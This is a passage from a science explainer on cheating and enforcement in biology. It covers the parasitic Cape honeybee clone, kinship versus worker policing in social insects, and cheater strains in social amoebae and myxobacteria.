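A perfect match among workers of one colony can mislead, because they share long stretches of chromosome and a neighbouring difference could be responsible. In *Social Parasitism in the Honeybee (Apis mellifera) Is Not Controlled by a Single SNP*, published the same year, Christmas, Smith and colleagues looked for the change in honeybees from around the world. It was common in some populations whose workers did not lay daughters. They also sequenced three Cape queens that had developed without fertilisation, and none had it. The change was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary.

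Oldroyd co-wrote that rebuttal, and his laboratory then proposed a different gene. BEE lab's *Sex and the single bee* describes how the Sydney group mated Cape queens with males of the neighbouring African subspecies, then mated the hybrid daughters with Cape males. Half the workers in the resulting colonies inherited the Cape version of the gene from both parents and could lay daughters. The group sequenced 49 of these bees' female offspring and found only one place in the genome consistently associated with the ability, the gene *GB45239* on chromosome 11. All the Cape bees they examined had the associated variants, and no other honeybees did. The gene probably helps to separate chromosomes during cell division, which would fit a trait in which two chromosome sets rejoin.

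This is better evidence than the chromosome 1 result, because the gene passed the worldwide comparison that the earlier candidate failed, but the finding and the rebuttal both come largely from one research group. *Attack of the dark clones* (2021), a later genetic study of South African bees, could not test the chromosome 1 claim because its data included no variants in the relevant part of that gene.

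Besides laying eggs that become daughters, a parasitic worker must activate her ovaries in a foreign colony and produce a queen's scent. Several regions of the genome probably affect these traits, which may be why most Cape workers never become successful parasites.

### The clone of 1990

In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape colonies from the south of South Africa to the north, the home of the African subspecies *Apis mellifera scutellata*. African colonies there soon began dying in large numbers. The cause was Cape workers that had entered the colonies and were laying eggs. Genetically, these workers were all the offspring of one worker. BEE lab puts the number of her descendants in the billions.

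Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, identified two abilities behind the invasion. The clone's workers can activate their ovaries in a host colony that still has its queen, and they lay eggs that the host's workers fail to kill, although they would kill an ordinary worker's eggs. Martin and colleagues describe the host society as "unable to control the selfish actions of its members".

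The clone's workers imitate a queen better than ordinary laying workers do. They copy the esters on queens' eggs and the secretions of a queen's jaw and back glands, so host workers treat them as queens. The hosts may be unusually susceptible to this. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens through regulation of worker mandibular secretions* (2018) notes that many workers in African subspecies escape the sterility that a queen normally imposes, while European workers seldom do. Its main finding is that queens can suppress a parasite's jaw-gland secretions. A host queen therefore has some power over parasites, though it often fails in infested colonies.

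Parasites may also use the layout of the hive. In infested colonies, their brood first appears away from the queen. Pirk (2001), in *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, found that host workers failed to remove eggs further from her, and gave this as a reason why African colonies are easy to take over. Both observations would fit the idea that the queen's scent prompts workers to police and that this scent weakens with distance.

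Guard bees inspect arrivals at the hive entrance and could also stop parasites there, but they do not single out parasitic Cape workers, according to Beekman, Wossler and colleagues in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment*. Honeybees often drift into the wrong hive by accident, and the Widnes study cited a finding that such strays can make up 14% of a colony's adult workers. A colony that lets in this many strays is easy for a parasite to enter.

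Other social bees do remove foreign workers' eggs. Holland, Zanette and colleagues, in *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, put 744 worker-laid eggs into ten bumblebee colonies. Bumblebee workers start laying in their own colony only late in the season, so before then any worker's egg must come from an outsider. In this early period, 15% of the foreign workers' eggs survived for 20 hours, compared with 24% of eggs from the colony's own workers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because foreign layers are rare and so selection to police them should be weaker. Egg removal can therefore protect a colony against parasites as well as its own members, but only if workers can tell the parasite's eggs from the queen's.

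### How an infested colony collapses

Once a few parasites are established, the host's workers feed the parasites' larvae better than their own. These larvae grow into more parasites, which lay eggs and do none of the colony's work. At some point the colony loses its queen, and no new African workers replace the ones that die. Fewer and fewer bees gather food and tend brood, while the number of layers rises. The colony shrinks and dies, and the surviving parasites leave for others. They can drift into neighbouring hives, disperse further on their own, or join a swarm that later merges with another colony.

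*Cancer: an emergent property of disturbed resource-rich environments?* (2015) calls the Cape bee clone a lethal and highly contagious "social cancer". Most tumours cannot leave their host, but the clone and a few animal tumours can. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, all females normally both work and reproduce without mating, but the same paper describes a cheating lineage that lays more eggs and does little of the work.

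### How a parasite that kills its host persists

A parasite that kills every colony it enters can survive indefinitely if it reaches new colonies fast enough. If an infested colony lasts *L* months and its parasites take over *m* healthy colonies a month, that colony leads to *mL* new infested colonies before it dies. The infestation grows whenever *mL* is greater than 1. In a hypothetical case where a colony lasts four months and its parasites take over one new colony every two months, two infested colonies replace each one that dies. As healthy colonies become scarce, *m* falls and the spread slows. The parasite dies out only if *mL* stays below 1, because too few healthy colonies remain within reach or because hosts resist better.

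A parasite that killed more slowly would have a larger *L* and more time to spread. But within a colony, the workers that lay fastest and suppress their rivals leave the most offspring, even if the colony dies sooner. These are the two levels of selection from the first section, except that the parasites do not have to wait for a colony to reproduce before spreading to another.

Cloning also helps the Cape bee spread between colonies. Anarchic bees can spread their genes to other colonies only through sons, and mating then mixes those genes with a queen's. A daughter of the Cape clone inherits her mother's whole combination of traits almost unchanged and can repeat her mother's behavior in another hive.

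By 2019 the clone had lasted about thirty years, far longer than any of the colonies it infested. It occupied about 275,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom, and beekeepers were losing thousands of colonies a year, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019). *Genetic diversity and population structure of two subspecies of western honey bees* (2020) still described Cape bees as a significant problem in the north. These figures are several years old, so the clone's range and toll may have changed. African colonies have some resistance, and they respond more strongly to parasites after an earlier infestation.

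## Are sterile insect workers altruists or coerced?

Most honeybee workers never lay an egg, although they have working ovaries. Egg removal explains why the few eggs workers lay seldom become males, but it does not by itself explain why so few workers lay. Biologists have proposed two explanations. The first, voluntary altruism, is that workers pass on more genes by raising relatives than by competing to have sons. The second, enforced altruism, is that many workers would pass on more genes by laying eggs if nestmates did not destroy them.

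Calling workers altruists or coerced doesn't imply that they make a choice. Worker bees have removed one another's eggs for so many generations that selection has favoured workers whose ovaries stay inactive while the colony has a queen. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a more direct pressure in some ants, whose workers attack a nestmate that lays eggs. The attacks can make her ovaries shrink.

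### One mother and one father

The best evidence for kinship as an explanation concerns how workers first evolved. The first helpers were probably daughters that stayed in their mother's nest when they could have left to breed. A female's relatedness to her own offspring is 1/2. If her mother mated with only one male, her relatedness to her siblings also averages 1/2. In bees, wasps and ants it is 3/4 for a sister and 1/4 for a brother, which gives the same average if the mother rears equal numbers of both. Raising one extra sibling therefore passes on as many of a helper's genes, on average, as raising one offspring of her own, so even a small advantage from working in an established nest favours helping.

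If the mother has *k* mates who father equal shares of her daughters, the average relatedness to siblings falls to

1/4 + 1/(4*k*).

If a queen mates with two males, a helper's average relatedness to her siblings is 3/8, and natural selection favors helping only if she raises more than 1.33 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up. With ten mates, she has to raise more than 1.8. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma developed this reasoning into the monogamy hypothesis, which holds that a permanently sterile caste can evolve only where each female mates with one male for life.

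In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing the mating habits of ancestral queens from those of 267 living species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight independently evolved social lineages they examined, the ancestral queens had mated once. Queens with more than two effective mates appeared only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to reproduce as queens do. Ågren and colleagues likewise conclude that physically distinct workers seem to have evolved only under monogamy. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* supports this with a population-genetic model in which monogamy always favours workers that give up reproduction to help their siblings, unless genetic constraints prevent it.

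Coercion might also have created the first workers. In 1974 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed that parents could have forced their offspring to help, and queens in some simple societies do control their daughters. In one Australian bee, the queen can keep mated daughters from re-entering the nest. But that bee's group has lived socially for about 40 million years, so the behaviour may have evolved long after the first helpers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion started insect societies. They also argue that a daughter loses nothing by raising full siblings instead of offspring if she can raise as many, so she would have no reason to resist. If coercion could easily produce workers, insect societies should be more common than they are.

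### How many workers kinship would keep from laying

Relatedness among honeybee workers is only about 0.3 because their queen mates with many males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers predict how many workers would lay eggs if nobody removed the eggs.

Suppose that *e* workers lay and *w* workers do not. A worker that starts laying replaces about 1/*e* of the colony's males with her own sons. She also stops working, so the colony raises about 1/*w* fewer young queens and males. Selection favours more layers until the gain equals the loss:

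(1/*e*)(*r*ₛ − *r*ₘ) = (1/*w*)(*r*_f + *r*ₘ).

Here *r*ₛ is a worker's relatedness to her sons, *r*ₘ to the average male that the colony rears, and *r*_f to her sisters. In large colonies without policing, nearly all males would be workers' sons. On the scale that sets a worker's relatedness to her own son at 1, her relatedness to the average male then equals her relatedness to her sisters, *R*. The proportion of workers that lay settles at

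(1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*).

If kinship alone restrained workers, 14% would lay eggs in a colony whose queen mated once, 33% if she had two mates and 54% if she had ten, as in a honeybee colony.

Policing changes the result by reducing a worker's gain from laying eggs without reducing the loss to the colony. A worker that lays still does less work for the colony, but a honeybee worker's egg is only about a sixtieth as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) showed in *When Resistance Is Useless* that policing can remove the incentive to act selfishly altogether, which they call acquiescence.

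The same reasoning applies to a female larva that could become either a queen or a worker. If larvae controlled their own development, 20% to 56% should become queens, depending on how many males their mother mated with. In honeybees, only about 0.01% do. Adult workers control how much food each larva gets and rear queens in special large cells.

In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adult workers cannot limit the number of queens through food, because queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells. Up to 20% of female larvae become queens, close to the prediction for once-mated mothers, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The workers kill the surplus. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, another stingless bee, some larvae in worker cells become miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies. Only 0.6% of the females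 in worker cells become queens, a far smaller share than in *Melipona*, where larvae have more to gain from becoming queens.

### Ten species compared

If policing keeps workers from laying eggs, fewer should lay in species where policing is more effective, and if kinship does, fewer should lay where workers are more closely related. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested both predictions in nine wasps and the honeybee, the only ten species with all the necessary data. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed that her ovaries contained an egg at least half the size of a mature one. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker-laid egg was to survive than a queen-laid one, so 100% means that no worker-laid eggs survived.

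The table lists their data in order of relatedness. The last column applies the formula above to each species.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen | Predicted from kinship alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | 54% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% | 37% |
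| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 32% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 27% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 23% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% | 19% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | 19% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 17% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 14% |

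In colonies with a queen, the proportion of reproductive workers fell steeply as policing became more effective (correlation −0.94). The proportion was higher in species with more closely related workers (correlation 0.82), the opposite of what kinship alone predicts. It was lowest in the honeybee, whose workers were the least related, and highest in the paper wasp, whose workers were the most closely related.

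Policing explains this reversal. Workers that are less related to one another gain more by destroying one another's eggs, so policing tends to be stricter where relatedness is low. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and the pattern reverses. In queenless colonies, more closely related workers laid less, as Hamilton's rule predicts, with a correlation of −0.79 between relatedness and laying.

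All but one of these ten species belong to the same family of wasps, so they are not independent tests. Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry by comparing differences between related branches of the family tree, and the results held. Losing a queen also removes her scent and her attacks on laying workers, so comparing colonies with and without queens does not isolate the effect of egg removal. In the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, losing the queen barely changed how many workers were reproductive, even though policing destroys most of the workers' eggs. The deterrent effect seems strongest in the honeybee and the two wasps whose workers are least related to each other.

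Kinship also predicts how the species rank better than it predicts the exact percentage of workers that lay eggs. The formula includes the young queens a colony loses when a worker stops working, but a queenless colony generally cannot rear any. Without that term, the formula would predict that 70% of queenless honeybee workers lay, about twice the observed figure.

### Does kinship explain the policing?

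Enforcement may still depend on kinship if workers police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Workers' sons should then be common where a single queen mated once and rare where she mated many times. Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller tested this in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) with genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, and found no significant relationship.

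Workers produced less than 10% of the males in 72% of the species, and more than half in only 10%. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons, yet in 30 of these they produced less than 10% of the males. With this many species, the survey had a good chance of detecting a strong effect of kinship but could have missed a moderate one. Hammond and Keller suspected that most known cases of policing came from species whose queens mate with many males because that was where biologists had looked for it.

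Comparisons within species also gave little support to the kinship explanation. In four ant species, whether males were sons of the queen or of workers did not vary with relatedness as predicted. Workers in three of these species do adjust the ratio of males to females in line with relatedness, so they seem able to detect how closely related they are but don't seem to use this to decide whose sons to rear.

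Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a larger analysis, whose results they report in the 2008 review. Across 90 species, workers' sons averaged 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference supports kinship as the explanation for why workers' sons are so rare in the first group. But kinship does not explain why they are also uncommon in most species in the second group, where queens still produce about six-sevenths of the males on average.

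Species whose queens mate many times differ from others in many ways besides relatedness. A better test would compare colonies of one species in which some queens mate once and others several times. In 2000 Foster and Ratnieks reported that Saxon wasp workers seemed to police only if their queen had mated with several males. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues re-examined the species in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (2011), using 11 Danish colonies with queens, and found no such relationship.

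The share of males produced by workers depended on the age of the nest and where in it the males grew up. On average, workers had produced 10% of the males in the large cells, where colonies also rear new queens, and 57% of those in the small cells. Workers' sons made up at most 8% of the small-cell males in the three least complete nests, and 49% to 100% in the other eight. One of the highest figures, 98.7%, came from a colony whose queen had 2.77 effective mates, where kinship should have favoured strict policing. The chemicals on the workers' bodies probably did not reveal how many mates their queen had, so workers may have been unable to adjust. Bonckaert and colleagues thought the earlier result might have been a coincidence, though populations of the wasp may also differ.

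### Other reasons to eat a sister's egg

Hammond and Keller favoured the efficiency explanation, that policing evolved because worker reproduction wastes the colony's labour and food. The waste need not be large for policing to evolve, but the amount varies. In an experiment on the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, worker reproduction did the colony little or no harm.

Foster and Ratnieks (2001) proposed that workers police to change the sex ratio. In a colony with a once-mated queen, a worker is related by 3/4 to her sisters but by only 1/4 to her brothers, so she gains if the colony rears more new queens and fewer males. All workers' eggs are male, and eating them is an easy way to shift food towards sisters.

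Workers may also police because they are rivals. If the queen mated once, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 3/8 to another worker's son. She therefore gains by eating another worker's egg and laying her own in its place, and this holds however many males the queen mated with.

For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each and estimated that workers laid half of all the male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91% of the workers' eggs were gone, compared with 4% of the queen's. The queen and the workers each did about half of the policing. Workers also attacked nestmates that were trying to lay, and stopped 14% of attempts. In five cases the attacker had just laid an egg herself. Wenseleers and colleagues suggested calling this "corrupt" policing, by analogy with officials who abuse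 their authority, but five cases are few and they called for further tests.

Stronger evidence comes from bumblebees. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing*, watched ten colonies of *Bombus terrestris*, whose queens mate once. Late in the season, workers laid 2.6 eggs an hour and the queen laid 1.2, but only about 7% of the workers' eggs were not eaten. Of the eggs eaten, the queen ate about half, workers seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate the remaining 23%. Dissections showed active ovaries in 17 of 22 egg-eating workers, compared with 36 of 96 others. The workers' eggs hatched about as often as the queen's, so the bees were not just clearing out dead eggs.

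Rivalry explains only part of the bumblebees' behaviour. Some egg-eaters had inactive ovaries, although Zanette and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been preparing to lay. It is harder to explain why workers ate only one another's eggs. A laying worker is less related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she should prefer to replace the queen's eggs with her own. Tree wasp workers that ate the queen's eggs would risk destroying sisters, because many of those eggs are female. Bumblebee workers would run little of this risk, because the queen lays almost only male eggs by the time workers begin to lay.

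### How the explanations fit together

Kinship best explains how workers first evolved, while enforcement best explains why so few of them now lay eggs in species such as the honeybee. These explanations are compatible, because policing changes the benefits and costs in Hamilton's rule. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten gives up very little by not laying. But she must still be related to the young she raises, or she would gain nothing by working.

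A plausible sequence begins with daughters that helped a once-mated mother because siblings were worth as much to them as offspring. Some daughters still laid eggs, and the queen and rival layers ate many of them. The workers' egg-eating may have been only competition at first, which would not count as enforcement under Ågren and colleagues' definition. In some lineages, queens later began to mate with many males. Workers were then less related to other workers' sons, so even those that never laid eggs benefited from destroying those workers' eggs. Policing became stricter, and fewer workers laid eggs.

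Bumblebees support this order of events, because their small colonies with once-mated queens probably resemble those of the honeybee's ancestors. Bumblebees have nearly all the elements of honeybee policing without the relatedness that favours it in honeybees. The European hornet, a wasp from an early branch of its family, also fits, because its workers police although their queen mates once. Hammond and Keller inferred from this that policing is older than the differences among the hornet's living relatives.

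Several groups remain hard to explain. In some fungus-growing ants with once-mated queens, workers produce few or no males, but in 2008 it was still unclear whether these ants eat workers' eggs. Workers of some stingless bees are completely sterile, so there is no worker reproduction to police. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produced about 85% of the males in that species, even though at least four of the five colonies sampled had a queen. Neither relatedness nor colony size explains why two bumblebee species differ so much.

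The monogamy hypothesis also leaves open why natural selection favored helping. Monogamy lowers the threshold to one extra sibling per lost offspring, but a helper still has to exceed it, and many monogamous animals have never evolved workers. The question is hard to settle because, as Allen argued in 2025, nobody can directly measure the benefit and cost in Hamilton's rule. A single threshold is also too simple if a second helper adds less than the first, and that case needs van Veelen's general version of the rule.

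## Cheaters among social amoebae and myxobacteria

Some microbes build bodies by gathering cells that have been living apart, which biologists call aggregative multicellularity. Many of the cells then die, while the rest survive as spores. Because these bodies don't grow from a single cell, their cells may not be related, and a cheating strain can join a body that other strains build.

The best-studied examples are the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* and the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. Both live in soil, but they are very distant relatives that independently evolved the habit of gathering into multicellular groups. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the two species keep cheaters in check.

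### Building a body from separate cells

*Dictyostelium* amoebae normally crawl through the soil alone, eating bacteria. When they starve, they release a chemical that attracts other amoebae, and about 10,000 collect in a mound. The mound becomes a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. When the slug stops, roughly the front 20% of its cells die and form a stiff stalk. The rest flow up the stalk and become hardy spores at the top, where they have a better chance of reaching new feeding grounds. The stalk and spores together make up the fruiting body.

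*Myxococcus* cells hunt other bacteria in groups and form fruiting bodies when they starve. More than 100,000 cells gather, but only 1% to 10% become spores, according to *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* (Weltzer, Roy and colleagues, 2026). About 80% burst, and most of the rest remain as ordinary cells around the edge.

A stalk cell's death does little harm to its genes if the spores are its clones. In a chimera, a body made of two or more strains, one strain can supply less than its share of the stalk. Suppose two strains each supply 50 of the 100 cells in a slug, and 20 cells must form the stalk. If each strain supplies half the stalk, each gets 40 spores. If one supplies none of it, that strain gets 50 spores and the other gets 30.

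Biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann began to study *Dictyostelium* in 1998 and soon found that when they mixed pairs of wild strains, some strains supplied more than their share of the spores, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*.

There seem to be many ways to cheat. For example, a mutation can make a cell less sticky, so that it slides to the back of the slug, where cells become spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) reports that one search through *Dictyostelium* mutants found more than 100 genes whose loss appeared to cause cheating. Most of the cheaters in that search were facultative, meaning they cheat when mixed with other strains but form normal fruiting bodies alone. Obligate cheaters cannot form a proper fruiting body without cooperators.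 They are more dangerous, because if they replaced the cooperators, no remaining strain could build one.

### High relatedness in the wild

Wild fruiting bodies contain mostly close relatives. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) measured this directly in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*. They collected 88 fruiting bodies from deer dung in Virginia and tested the DNA of each one whole. Of these, 68 contained a single strain, and average relatedness was 0.86 or more. They then tested 1,039 individual spores from 75 other fruiting bodies, of which 69 contained a single strain. Average relatedness in this sample was 0.975, higher than in most insect colonies.

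This leaves little room for a cheater that does badly alone. Suppose a quarter of the cells normally die in the stalk, as Gilbert and colleagues assumed. A cell that always avoids the stalk has 4/3 the usual chance of becoming a spore, provided cooperators are there to build the stalk. Now suppose a rare mutant strain spends a fraction *a* of its time in fruiting bodies made only of its own cells, where it produces a fraction *s* fewer spores than a normal strain would. Its success compared with a normal strain is

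*a*(1 − *s*) + (4/3)(1 − *a*),

and it spreads only if this is greater than 1, which requires

*s* < (1 − *a*)/(3*a*).

If 92% of fruiting bodies contain a single strain, as in the second sample, the mutant spreads only if it loses less than 3% of its spores when alone. With the first sample's figure of 77%, the limit is 10%. Even after allowing for sampling error, Gilbert and colleagues put the limit at about 17%.

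They tested the argument on an obligate cheater that lacks a working copy of the gene *fbxA*. In mixtures with normal cells, this mutant produced more than its share of the spores at every frequency they tried, up to 75%, while the total number of spores fell. The two strains grew equally fast as single cells, so the mutant's advantage came from the social stage. A rare mutant's relatedness to its group equals its share of that group, so the mixtures could represent different degrees of relatedness. Above a relatedness of about 0.25, the mutant did worse than normal cells on their own and could not have spread.

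Gilbert and colleagues also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally. Many of the spores came from the same fruiting bodies, so they are not 3,316 independent samples. But they are better evidence than the usual soil surveys, where collectors recognise social amoebae by their fruiting bodies and would normally discard a strain that cannot form them.

Much of this relatedness may come from how microbes grow. An amoeba divides into two identical cells that stay near each other, so starving cells tend to gather with members of their own clone. In laboratory populations, founding spores need only be a couple of millimetres apart to produce patches of close relatives. Even well-mixed strains separate as a colony spreads, because only the cells at its edge have room to divide, and the descendants of each one form a widening sector.

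Wild *Myxococcus* shows the same pattern. Researchers sequenced 120 samples from six fruiting bodies and found that samples from the same body differed by only a few recent mutations.

### Taking relatedness away

In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Strassmann, Queller and a colleague published an experiment that removed this protection. They started 24 populations of *Dictyostelium* from a single strain. In each round they let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and put a million on a fresh plate. A new cheater therefore landed among cells it could exploit instead of its own descendants.

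After 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 populations cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the cells in a population had descendants that could not form fruiting bodies on their own, and in one population 69% did.

These cells might have lost the ability for other reasons, such as a mutation that helped them feed. Walker and colleagues therefore examined amoebae from a similar experiment in which researchers moved the cells to new plates every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. After 30 rounds, none of about 2,000 clones had lost the ability entirely, though around 3% formed misshapen fruiting bodies. The cells in this comparison came from different strains, but the result suggests that the social stage favoured the loss.

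Walker and colleagues also sequenced the populations from the 2011 experiment. More than half had mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, which codes for a cell-surface receptor. In three populations with mutations in the first half of the gene, 89% of the clones that could not fruit had a mutation there, compared with 4% of those that could. Mutations in the second half were not linked to whether a clone could fruit. Selection probably favoured the changes in *grlG*, because unrelated populations are unlikely to collect so many in one gene by chance. The receptor's normal function is still uncertain.

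The 2011 study also estimated how much protection a single-cell bottleneck gives. The researchers grew 90 lines of amoebae and repeatedly restarted each line from one randomly chosen colony grown from a single cell. This left natural selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. After almost 1,000 generations, none of the lines had lost the ability to fruit. With no losses in roughly 100,000 generations across all the lines, the true rate of loss is probably below about 3 in 100,000 per generation.

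The researchers calculated from this limit that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheaters threatened cooperation. Doubling 100 times produces about 10³⁰ cells, far more than a blue whale has. A bottleneck therefore protects even a very large body from the kind of cheater that took over the mixed populations. But it does not stop a new mutant from multiplying within one body, as cancer does in animals that start from one cell.

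*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compared two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse. It fell in every population of the variant that could, and spore yield there dropped to a third on average. The cause was mutants that invested less in parts of the body other than spores and did better when they fused with cooperators.

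### Recognising relatives

When strains do meet, their cells can recognize the difference and separate. *Dictyostelium* cells have two surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, that vary greatly between strains. TgrC1 acts as a signal and TgrB1 as its receptor, and the two bind well only if they match. Cells whose versions differ enough form separate slugs, although the slugs sometimes fuse later. In one experiment, this sorting kept an obligate cheater out of the fruiting bodies of an incompatible strain.

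*Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* reports that kin recognition works while the cells are gathering and then switches off. The cheaters tested in the study cheated early but not late in development, so recognition is active when cheating is possible.

These proteins also influence which cells die. Biologists once imagined a gene that would give its carriers a green beard and make them help others who had one. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) argue in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* that the Tgr genes are a real example. They made cells whose TgrB1 receptor was always active and mixed them with an equal number of normal cells. The altered cells gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells made about 24% more spores than they would have made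 alone.

Cells without the receptor did the opposite. Alone, fewer than 3% of them became spores. In an equal mixture with normal cells, they made more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells made 24% fewer. They could exploit only partners with the same version of TgrC1. These cheaters still carry the signal that activates their partner's receptor, but have no receptor to respond to the partner's signal.

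Recognition therefore restricts this cheater to exploiting cells whose signals match its own. It can arise by mutation inside a clone, where recognition offers no defence because all the cells' signals match. But its descendants usually end up together, and they make few spores without normal cells.

Sorting is imperfect. *D. discoideum* strains mix quite readily in the laboratory, while several related species, such as *D. purpureum*, separate more completely. For wild *D. discoideum*, the patchy growth of clones may matter more than recognition.

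*Myxococcus* strains also recognise outsiders, and many kill them. The cells inject toxins into their neighbours through a molecular syringe called a type VI secretion system, but clonemates carry proteins that make them immune. Weltzer and colleagues mixed a strain from a German forest with a standard laboratory strain originally from Iowa. Within four hours, nearly 14% of the cells had burst. The few fruiting bodies that later formed each contained only one strain, usually the German one.

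When Weltzer and colleagues disabled the syringe in both strains, the strains built fruiting bodies together and both produced spores. They still separated into different regions within each fruiting body, so *Myxococcus* must also have gentler ways of separating strains.

It is unclear whether the killing evolved to control cheaters. Without the killing, the German strain made somewhat more spores in the mixture than alone, and the laboratory strain made about as many. With it, both made fewer. So in this pair, killing reduced spore production more than sharing a fruiting body did. Jahan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which *Myxococcus* populations that evolved in isolation soon became incompatible with one another. Incompatibility can therefore arise as a by-product of other changes, in which case it would not count as enforcement.

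### When one gene has two effects

A mutation that helps a cell cheat may also harm it in another way. During development, a chemical called DIF-1 causes some *Dictyostelium* cells to become stalk. Cells need the gene *dimA* to respond to DIF-1, so a mutant without *dimA* ought to cheat successfully by not becoming stalk.

Kevin Foster and colleagues tested this in 2004. The mutant cells moved to the part of the slug where spores form, but most of them failed to mature into spores, for reasons still unknown. The mutant left fewer spores than its normal partners and would lose at any level of relatedness. By contrast, an *fbxA* mutant makes few spores alone but gains when mixed with normal cells, so only high relatedness keeps it from spreading.

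Sometimes the penalty for cheating appears only in a natural setting, so a laboratory test can make a mutant look like more of a threat than it is. Mutants that lack an adhesion protein made by the gene *csaA* cheat their ancestor on agar, the jelly used in laboratory dishes, perhaps by slipping to the back of the slug. On soil they fail because they are not sticky enough to join the group.

Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects. Ågren and colleagues count it as self-enforcement if selection has favoured a link between selfishness and a personal cost. The experiments on *dimA* show that the link exists, but not how it arose. Jahan and colleagues describe another possibility, that genes for cooperation without such a link disappeared as cheaters spread, so the ones we see today are a biased sample.

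Such protection might also be temporary. In 2018 dos Santos, Ghoul and West argued that later mutations would separate the two effects, leaving the cheater with its advantage but without the penalty. For example, a mutant could make the adhesion protein while the amoebae gather and stop making it in the slug. Jahan and colleagues accept that such separation will often happen but doubt that it is always possible. They compare the problem to ageing, which probably persists partly because genes that help young animals harm old ones. If mutations could easily separate those effects, evolution should already have done so. Even a temporary penalty might help a new form of cooperation spread until it is common enough to survive without the penalty.

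### Evolving resistance to cheaters

Cooperators can also evolve resistance to a particular cheater. Anupama Khare and colleagues showed this in 2009 with *chtC*, a facultative *Dictyostelium* cheater. They put normal cells through four rounds of development with *chtC*, which they kept from evolving, and isolated a mutant that the cheater could not exploit. They called the mutant a "noble" resister because it cheated neither *chtC* nor its own ancestor.

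Two further experiments suggest that resistance evolves readily. In one, a laboratory strain evolved defences against a strong cheater after only ten rounds of social development. The cheater could not evolve in that experiment either, which made resistance easier to evolve. In 2015 Levin and colleagues let both sides evolve. The cooperators still became resistant to obligate cheaters before the cheaters could take over, and they did not become cheaters themselves.

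A strain that resists cheaters benefits directly because more of its own cells become spores, so it does not need to be closely related to the rest of the group. But resistance to one cheater may not work against another. A population could face many kinds of cheater, because more than 100 genes can produce cheating when they fail.

### Collapse and recovery in *Myxococcus*

*Myxococcus* cheaters can arise without any selection for cheating. When researchers grew the bacteria for many generations with plenty of food, some lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies properly. Some of these lines produced more than their share of the spores when they were mixed with their ancestor and starved.

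A simple example shows why such a strain can destroy its own population. Suppose cheaters start as 1% of a well-mixed population and always leave twice as many spores per cell as cooperators, so the ratio of cheaters to cooperators doubles each round. Suppose also that the total number of spores depends on the proportion of cooperators.

| Rounds of starvation | Cheaters' share | Spores, compared with no cheaters |
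|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 7 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
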